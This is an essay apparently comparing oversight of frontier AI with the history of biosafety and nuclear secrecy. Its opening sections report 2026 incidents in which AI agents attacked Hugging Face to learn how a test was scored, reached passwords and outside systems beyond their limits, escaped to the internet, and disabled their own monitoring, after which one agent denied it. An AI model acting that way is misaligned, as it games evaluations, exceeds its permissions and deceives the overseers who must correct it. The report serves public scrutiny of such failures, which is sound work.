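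OpenAI listed some of its own choices among the causes. It had set the agents 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that during training it had sometimes rewarded models for getting round a task instead of doing it, which may have strengthened the habit. It did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini points out, so outsiders cannot judge whether the wording contributed.

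### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour, but only for the week from 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They also found that, contrary to a common belief, the agents already had the answers to the test and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate.

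OpenAI cooperated with the investigators much more than it had to. They planned to spend two days at the company at the end of July, but it invited them back twice in August, once to answer their questions and once to supply a fuller set of records (METR, 2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

But the investigation was narrow. It did not cover the warnings in May and June, or the days after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored passwords and keys. The investigators could not run the model chiefly responsible, which OpenAI had locked away. Redwood Research writes that OpenAI removed some important information and that the two sides could not agree on how to describe it. The investigators' remit also did not include confirming OpenAI's separate report. The public therefore has independent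 evidence of what the agents did for one week in July, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew beforehand.

### Other companies and other victims

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered real organisations' systems during tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, and it disclosed a fourth case in September. The Anthropic and Meta disclosures came in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that the attack prompted both companies to check their own records, or at least to publish what they found.

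Australia waited longer for news than Hugging Face did. An OpenAI agent reportedly gained access in June to non-public data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI told the government weeks after learning of the access, SBS News reported in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic inquiry into whether other government systems were affected, according to Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*.

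OpenAI may have needed time to confirm what had happened, since it was searching an enormous number of old records. By 26 September, it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). But when a government learns of a breach weeks late, it loses time it could have used to protect the people whose records were exposed.

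On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet and, according to the lawsuit, contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. In August, OpenAI had told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It is unclear whether this alert was in that class, but if it was, and the state is right about the two hours, staff took about four times as long as the rule allowed.

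| Case | Safeguard in place | What failed | Who noticed first | Time to disclosure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Isolated test environment | The isolation; monitoring was off and staff misread warnings | Hugging Face | 10 days after the break-in, one day after OpenAI traced it | Mandatory monitoring for powerful models; clearer rules on who can stop a run |
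| OpenAI and Medicare, June | Internal limits on agents | An agent reached non-public data | OpenAI appears to have known before the government | Weeks after OpenAI learned of it | Australia opened a forensic inquiry |
| Anthropic and three organisations, from April | Test environments meant to exclude real targets | Anthropic's test setup | Anthropic was the one to disclose it | More than three months in at least one case, if counted from the test | Anthropic paused some tests and training |
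| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Hardened isolation and automatic monitoring | A configuration error; allegedly, no automatic stop | OpenAI's monitoring | About five days | Training paused until 1 October; OpenAI fixed further flaws |

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in the summer of 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, so a company can hold back without such a promise,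 at least for a short time.

OpenAI paused training again after the escape on 20 September. The company says that training resumed 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, while California says the pause lasted five days. Both agree that training was under way again by 1 October. OpenAI appears to count from the day of the escape, and California from the announcement on 25 September.

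During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded in several ways, and the company fixed the flaws they had used. It said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though a harder route may exist. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The same week, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled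 their own monitoring* (2026).

These pauses gave OpenAI time for repairs but barely slowed the race. The two weeks in August and the 11 days in September total 25 days. In Gan's model, most of the fall in risk came from lengthening the most dangerous period by 51 months, and 25 days is less than 2% of that. A short stop is a sensible response to a specific fault, but it provides little evidence about whether a company would accept the kind of delay that the race models call for.

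The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public had the model and gave up a product it could have sold. Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. By November, the timing of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also uncertain, according to Inc. Russia, although OpenAI had not confirmed any link with the security incidents.

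OpenAI was under outside pressure by then. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it in August, and others had told it to preserve documents. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its limits would have been a legal risk as well as a safety risk, so the company may have shelved the model out of conscience, prudence or both. A company can also still use a model internally after shelving its public release, and the attack on Hugging Face came from internal use.

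### Self-correction, or correction after harm

A good case for trusting the companies can be made from this record. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI identified itself within two days of its own alert, although this was bound to bring investigations. OpenAI also notified more than 100 organisations, some of which might never have found out otherwise. It got faster at noticing trouble too, taking nearly eight weeks from the first sightings in late May to understand what its agents had done, but only minutes to detect the problem in September. Every new technology has accidents, and learning from a fairly small one may help a company avoid a much larger one.

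Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object that OpenAI made its main changes only after its agents had entered somebody else's systems. The precautions it adopted in August required no scientific discovery. The monitoring software already existed, and staff had already seen agents break the rules. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". This fits the argument from structural incentives, because after an accident a company stands to lose more from another scandal than from taking precautions. By then the accident has already burdened others, in this case Hugging Face and the organisations that had to check their systems.

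Up to July, the record supports the critics. Since then it has been mixed, with the shelved release but also the September escape. A fair test would be whether a company also corrects and discloses failures that outsiders haven't noticed. The gap between 27 public incidents and more than 80 is a bad sign, but a weak one, because OpenAI may have left out mostly trivial cases and may have told the affected organisations privately.

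Learning after harm is also less reassuring the larger the first serious failure is. The damage at Hugging Face stayed modest because the company's own staff contained the attack and because the agents were focused on how a test was scored. OpenAI's safeguards did little to limit it. Agents with the same abilities and a more destructive aim could have done far more damage in the nine days before OpenAI traced the break-in.

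METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. OpenAI has since published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models. If the logs included dangers that staff caught in time, they would provide the missing count of unpublicised successes. US aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses since the 1970s for much the same reason.

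Someone would still have to check that the logs were complete. California says OpenAI answered the state's investigative order of 30 September with a 14-page letter about events that were already public, and did not provide the documents the state had asked for. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so.

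## Biology: biosafety committees and review of dual-use research

Biologists restricted genetic engineering before anyone had reported an accident with it, while most of OpenAI's new precautions came after its agents had broken into another company. The biologists had two advantages that AI developers lack. Governments paid for most of their research, and the hazard was a microbe, which laboratories already had some experience containing.

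### The moratorium of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked him what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, scientists at a research conference raised similar worries with the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee.

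In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the leading technique. The request had no legal force, but no one is known to have violated it.

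Berg and four others then organised a meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, mostly molecular biologists, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The scientists argued for three days without settling much. On the last evening, the lawyers warned them that anyone who fell ill could sue, which by most accounts pushed them towards a decision. The next morning a large majority agreed to lift the moratorium and match precautions to risk. Low-risk experiments could go ahead on an open bench, while riskier ones needed controlled airflow, safety cabinets and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed not to attempt some experiments yet, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens.

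The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. Berg later explained that safety was the urgent question and that there was too little time for the rest.

The nearest equivalent in AI is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading developer paused. Many of the people who signed Berg's letter in 1974 would have done the experiments themselves, and they had little money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method that November, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Berg might have found it much harder to get those signatures five years later.

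### How the agreement became a condition of funding

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must apply the guidelines to all its research of that kind, including projects with other funding. Companies without NIH money don't have to follow them, though many have.

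In early 1977, less than a year after the guidelines were issued, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, that was racing other groups to copy the rat gene for insulin used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The public found out that September, when *Science* reported it. Members of Congress proposed more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have extended the rules to private laboratories. None passed, as scientists lobbied against them and early fears about the technique faded.

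This history suggests that governments would struggle to regulate frontier AI through research grants, because frontier developers don't need them. Some want government contracts, which would give officials similar leverage, but a company with enough private customers could decline them.

Another weakness of the guidelines, which AI law shares, is that they apply to a technique and not to a hazard. Granted AI, a company that helps researchers apply for grants, points out that the guidelines cover a laboratory that puts a harmless fluorescent protein into bacteria but not one that grows a natural disease-causing microbe. Similarly, California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, whatever they can do. Regulators choose such criteria because they are easy to check.

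In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that also covers natural pathogens and toxins. The new rules would apply to all laboratory research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, and would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

### One proposal before a biosafety committee

Suppose a university team wants to know how a protein helps tuberculosis bacteria survive in the body, and plans to put the gene for that protein into a harmless bacterium. The lead researcher sends the institutional biosafety committee a form describing the source of the gene, the bacterium that will receive it, the protein it should make and the proposed containment.

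The committee has at least five members, including two who represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. The committee checks whether the gene could make the harmless bacterium dangerous, whether the room and equipment are suitable, and whether the staff have the right training. The guidelines suggest the second of four biosafety levels for this experiment, but the committee can require a higher one. The team cannot start until the committee approves. If the researchers instead wanted to make a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors rely on, they might also need the NIH director's approval.

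| Biosafety level | Typical microbes | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill, such as laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Protective clothing and handwashing; work on an open bench |
| 2 | Cause disease that is usually treatable, such as salmonella | Trained staff, restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that creates droplets |
| 3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease when people breathe them in, such as tuberculosis | All open work in cabinets, two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inwards |
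| 4 | Often fatal and usually without an approved vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Suits with their own air supply or fully sealed cabinets, filtered exhaust air, showers on leaving, and an isolated building or zone |

In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic modelled the safeguards for its capability thresholds loosely on the four biosafety levels. The comparison works less well for assessing risks than for setting safeguards. A biosafety committee usually knows which microbe it is dealing with before the work begins, and can look up how people catch it. An AI developer has to train the model before testing it, and the tests may miss a dangerous capability.

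Developers could borrow a different habit from careful biology laboratories, which treat a suspicious sample as dangerous until somebody has identified it. A company could isolate and monitor every new model at the strictest level until its tests are complete. OpenAI did nearly the opposite when it left its July 2026 hacking tests unmonitored.

Containment also fails differently for AI models than for pathogens. Someone who steals a model's weights can leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and the thief can easily make more copies. An escaped virus also copies itself, but people recover and develop immunity, and vaccines can stop an outbreak, whereas no one can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

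### The bird flu experiments of 2011

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it could gain that ability. Each led a team that altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Kawaoka's team used a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic strain. The researchers hoped to convince officials that the threat was real and tell them which genetic changes to look for in wild birds.

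NIH helped pay for both projects, and both teams worked in high-containment laboratories with local approval. The United States had an expert panel for this kind of problem, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), but no rule required anyone to send it a proposal. It could consider the experiments only after both teams had finished and submitted papers, Fouchier's to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September.

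In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Supporters of the recommendation feared that a terrorist might use the methods, or that a less careful laboratory might repeat the experiments and have an accident. Opponents replied that people tracking wild viruses needed the details, that other scientists had to be able to check the results, and that too many people had seen the drafts to keep them secret. Officials considered sending the full papers only to those with a good reason to read them, but nobody had a workable system for choosing the recipients, and export and freedom-of-information laws complicated the plan.

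A meeting of 22 experts at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication. Many of them studied influenza, and they included Fouchier and Kawaoka. In March the NSABB reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the government had arranged the March meeting to favour that result. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence, which it granted in April. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

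In January 2012, 39 flu researchers also announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, which they later extended to a year. But both teams already had their main results when the pause was announced.

AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to release a model's weights, which they cannot take back. Unlike the journals, a company can also keep the model on its own computers and let approved customers use it there, as OpenAI did when it limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group.

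Earlier review would have helped more with the bird flu experiments than with many AI models. Both teams set out to learn whether the virus could spread between mammals, so a reviewer could have spotted the danger in the plan. A company that trains a general-purpose model aims for broad improvement and may not know beforehand that the model will become good at hacking.

### The pause of 2014 and the three reviews that followed

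The US government took more notice after a series of accidents in its own laboratories. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax they thought they had killed. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room on the NIH campus. The CDC also disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. Staff knew about the contamination for about six weeks before they told the agency's leaders. Warnings inside OpenAI also failed to reach the right people before the attack on Hugging Face.

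In October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Such experiments are a type of gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, told the *New York Times* in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later let 10 of them continue.

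New rules replaced the pause in December 2017. If an agency thought a proposal was likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, it had to send the proposal to a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services before funding it. The committee considered the risks, the benefits, and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. It reviewed three projects in about five years.

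There may have been few such experiments to review, researchers may have avoided them, or NIH staff may have referred too few. The rules covered only work likely to produce a virus that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and the staff who decided whether a project met that description worked for the agency that wanted to fund it. They decided that EcoHealth Alliance's project on bat coronaviruses, part of which took place in Wuhan, did not meet it. In January 2023, the department's inspector general found that NIH had monitored that grant poorly and that EcoHealth had submitted one progress report nearly two years late. The audit did not examine how the covid pandemic began.

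The government asked in February 2022 for a review of these rules and the older dual-use policies, according to NSABB (2023). The board recommended widening the definition to cover less dangerous starting viruses. AI companies have the same difficulty with their own frameworks, because an employee who decides that a model is below a threshold also decides that the stricter rules don't apply.

### Federal policy from 2024 to the end of 2026

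In May 2024, the White House published a broader policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, to take effect a year later. COGR, an association of research universities, says the policy vastly expanded the list of microbes, toxins and experiments that needed review and placed heavy new burdens on researchers and their institutions.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an order to replace the 2024 federal policy on dual-use research, which was due to take effect the next day. His order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write the new policy. They missed the deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

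The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* appeared on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that aims to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that might have such a result but does not clearly fall under the ban can go ahead after review.

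The lead researcher must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either group. If it might, a review group of at least five experts at the institution analyses the risks and benefits with the researcher. A single national body then advises the funding agency, usually within 90 days. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work does not qualify. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a prohibited result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that violates these rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

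The policy partly fixes the late discovery of 2011, because review comes before funding and continues during the work. However, SEJ's summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers. The American Society for Microbiology objects that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

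For now, much depends on guidance that agencies had until 17 November to publish. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps suspended projects on hold until that guidance and the national review body are in place. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review groups.

The policy mostly does not cover privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal life-science funds must report risky research even when others fund it, but companies with no federal money are strongly encouraged, not required, to follow similar procedures. A working group will consider further rules for private research, and the government concedes that it would need new legislation to stop all such work.

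Purely computational research is also exempt from the ban unless it involves certain foreign organisations or people. A team that uses AI to design a dangerous microbe therefore comes under the policy only when it proposes to make the microbe. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of federal agencies will monitor AI in biology instead. This arrangement is sensible if making the microbe remains the difficult part, but it offers little protection if somebody outside the funding system obtains the design.

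### Checks on orders for DNA

Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to a customer's specification. In 2002, researchers showed that they could build a working poliovirus from such DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups began to develop screening software in the years that followed. In 2009, leading suppliers formed a consortium with a shared procedure for checking customers and sequences, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government published its own voluntary guidance a year later.

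This is one of the better examples of self-regulation. The companies acted before the government did and paid for checks that their customers had not asked for. But a supplier that skipped the checks could charge less, which is another instance of the race problem. Major US suppliers now support a law that would bind their competitors too.

The first federal attempt to change this relied on funding. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) was to require researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screened. Suppliers could choose their own screening software (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

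A stricter policy replaced it on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the changes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. Suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory. It takes full effect in October 2027 but still applies only to buyers with federal life-science funding.

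Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he and other experts also warned of gaps in coverage and uncertain funding for NIST (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Such a modest target suggests that two decades of voluntary effort have left many suppliers out. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks US rules could still spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers.

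An AI company can screen people who use a model through its own service, much as DNA suppliers screen their customers. It can ask who they are, block dangerous requests and report suspicious ones. These checks stop working once anyone can download the model, because users no longer need to go through the company. Advanced chips are a closer match for made-to-order DNA, because training a frontier model takes a great many of them and few companies can make them. But a chip seller sees only how much computing power a customer buys, while a DNA supplier can check the sequence ordered.

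### Accidents and the quality of the committees

The US regulates the most dangerous microbes and toxins by law, not just through funding conditions. Anyone who possesses one of roughly 60 listed agents must register with the government, whoever funds the work, and report any theft, loss or release. Breaking these rules can be a crime. No US law requires a company to have a licence to possess a dangerous AI model.

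Richard Henkel and colleagues at the CDC counted 727 such reports between 2004 and 2010, or about two a week. The reported incidents led to 11 known infections among laboratory staff, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. There were about 66 reports for every infection, so regulators could learn a good deal from incidents that hurt no one. California's reporting rules for AI companies cover a much narrower set of events.

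Worldwide figures are less complete. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues searched published reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of pathogens. These are minimum figures, because many laboratories never publish their accidents. The consequences also vary widely. In 2004, a SARS outbreak that began at China's national virology institute infected nine people and killed one. In 1979, anthrax released from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed dozens.

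High containment helps only if staff know what they are handling. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes how the US Defense Department sent live anthrax to laboratories in several states and other countries for years, while its staff believed they had killed the bacteria. A faulty safety test can likewise lead an AI company to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

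There are few studies of the committees, and they are rather old. Margaret Race and Edward Hammond asked institutions with high-containment laboratories for their biosafety committees' minutes, and concluded in 2008 that many committees did not follow NIH's guidelines. Hammond had campaigned against the growth of biodefence research, so he was not neutral, but the guidelines did require institutions to release their minutes on request. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post new minutes online. Frontier AI developers do not publish minutes of the meetings where they decide whether a model is safe to release.

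Committees also depend on others to report problems. In December 2019, an air hose came loose from the protective hood of a trainee working with altered H5N1 in Kawaoka's laboratory. The journalist Alison Young reported in *USA Today* in 2023 that the university told NIH two months later, though the guidelines called for an immediate report. The university maintained that the trainee had faced no real risk of infection. The delay is more worrying because this was one of the most closely watched laboratories in the world.

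### Two verdicts on Asilomar

Asilomar's admirers have a strong case. The scientists who knew most about the technique were the first to warn of its dangers, and they delayed their own experiments when nobody could have forced them to. No one has traced an outbreak to the kind of gene-splicing they worried about in 1974. NIH started to relax its guidelines in 1978 as evidence of safety accumulated. It is hard to say how much the precautions contributed to this success, because the experiments may never have been very dangerous.

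Biologists have shown similar restraint more recently. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life and might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had been working towards such cells and gave up that goal, though nobody was close to making one. The US policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and bars federal funding for it.

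Critics mainly object to who took part. Senator Edward Kennedy said in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. Historians and scholars of science policy, including Susan Wright and Benjamin Hurlbut, have since argued that the organisers defined the problem as laboratory safety, which left only scientists qualified to solve it. The organisers also warned participants that if they failed to agree, the government would write the rules for them.

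Both verdicts can be right. Fear of outside regulation probably helped the scientists agree, so the meeting is weaker evidence that self-regulation works without such a threat. Agreement among leading scientists also doesn't always stop one who disagrees. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies before the technique was safe and had broad public support. In 2018, He Jiankui announced that he had created some anyway, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

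In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the planned experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents to study them. None of the panel's members was a molecular biologist, and its chairman ran a heating-oil business. After hearing from scientists on both sides for months, the panel recommended that the work go ahead under slightly stricter rules than NIH's. In 1977 the city made those rules binding on every laboratory, however it was funded, and Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. The case bears on the usual argument for excluding outsiders, which is that they would not understand the science. A similar panel on frontier AI would need developers to show it how they train and test their models, which no US law requires them to do.

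## Nuclear science and chemicals: secrecy, peer inspection and industry codes

No biologist seems to have broken the 1974 moratorium. Thirty-five years earlier, a few physicists had asked for similar restraint over nuclear fission, but their effort failed because of one refusal in Paris. The nuclear power industry later built a system of self-regulation that a US presidential commission held up as a model for oil companies. The chemical industry also built one, with much weaker results.

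### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart describes how Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and suggested in 1935 that physicists in a few friendly countries show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists thought the reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

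In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that chemists in Germany had split uranium. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real until somebody showed otherwise.

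By mid-March, experiments at Columbia had shown that each split released about two neutrons, barely enough for a chain reaction. German troops had just occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers.

Szilard and his friends then won over most of the people they needed. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support in Britain, and a rival team in Washington agreed to withhold its future results. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could build such a bomb or keep the physics secret, but he went along with the plan. The group also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, which published nearly all important American physics papers. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to prove who had made a discovery first, but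 the journals would delay printing them.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused in early April. Joliot believed in open, international science. He also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, two refugees had proposed. His team could lose the credit for its work on nuclear power, and then the funding, if it held back while others published. The team also expected a bomb to take many years, if it was possible at all.

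A mistaken American news release made it easier for Joliot to refuse. It reported that a team in Washington had already made the French discovery, so he replied that the proposal came too late. The US government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, gives a slightly different reason, that a letter had gone to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans joined the plan.

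Later that month the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible and prompted officially supported research in Britain and Germany. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, since a single team could release the information for everyone. Joliot's fear of losing credit and funding was also the kind of structural incentive that the race models describe.

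### How the physicists organised secrecy in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper on nuclear reactors and asked the journal not to print it until he gave permission. He also proposed paying young physicists extra for work they could not publish, since they had not yet established their reputations. The government committee on uranium left censorship to the scientists.

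That spring Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, also asked. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing the result could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Other historians, including Mark Walker, have argued that German officials knew purer carbon might work and judged it too expensive, so the secret may have mattered less.

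In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, apparently without seeing its connection to a bomb. Protests from other scientists helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, a member of the National Research Council, to organise a system in which journal editors agreed to send papers on fission to his committee. The committee cleared the harmless ones and circulated the rest privately, promising to publish them eventually under their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, although no law required anyone to cooperate.

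The war made physicists more willing to accept Breit's scheme, which also had practical advantages over the 1939 attempt. It came from a recognised institution, it protected authors' credit, and a handful of editors could enforce it. AI researchers can post papers online without an editor, so a similar committee would have much less control over them.

Szilard's campaign was meant only to keep the bomb from Germany, and the same physicists went on to help the United States build one. AI companies already keep many technical details from their rivals, which does little to slow their own work and makes it harder for outsiders to judge the risks.

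### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion then released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders.

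Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Bethe estimated that the first bomb would produce far too little heat and pressure to ignite the air. However, Physics Today notes that nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, so the estimate still rested on theory when the scientists tested the bomb in July 1945.

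Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote the best-known report on the question the year after the test, not before it as people sometimes assume. They concluded that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, even with much larger bombs. They also acknowledged an "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and recommended further work. The government kept the report classified until 1973.

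The claim that scientists put the risk at three in a million has a much weaker basis. It comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the risk had been higher than that, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. When a later writer repeated the figure, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible" (Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalled that Fermi offered to take bets on whether ignition would happen just before the test. This was probably a joke to relieve the tension.

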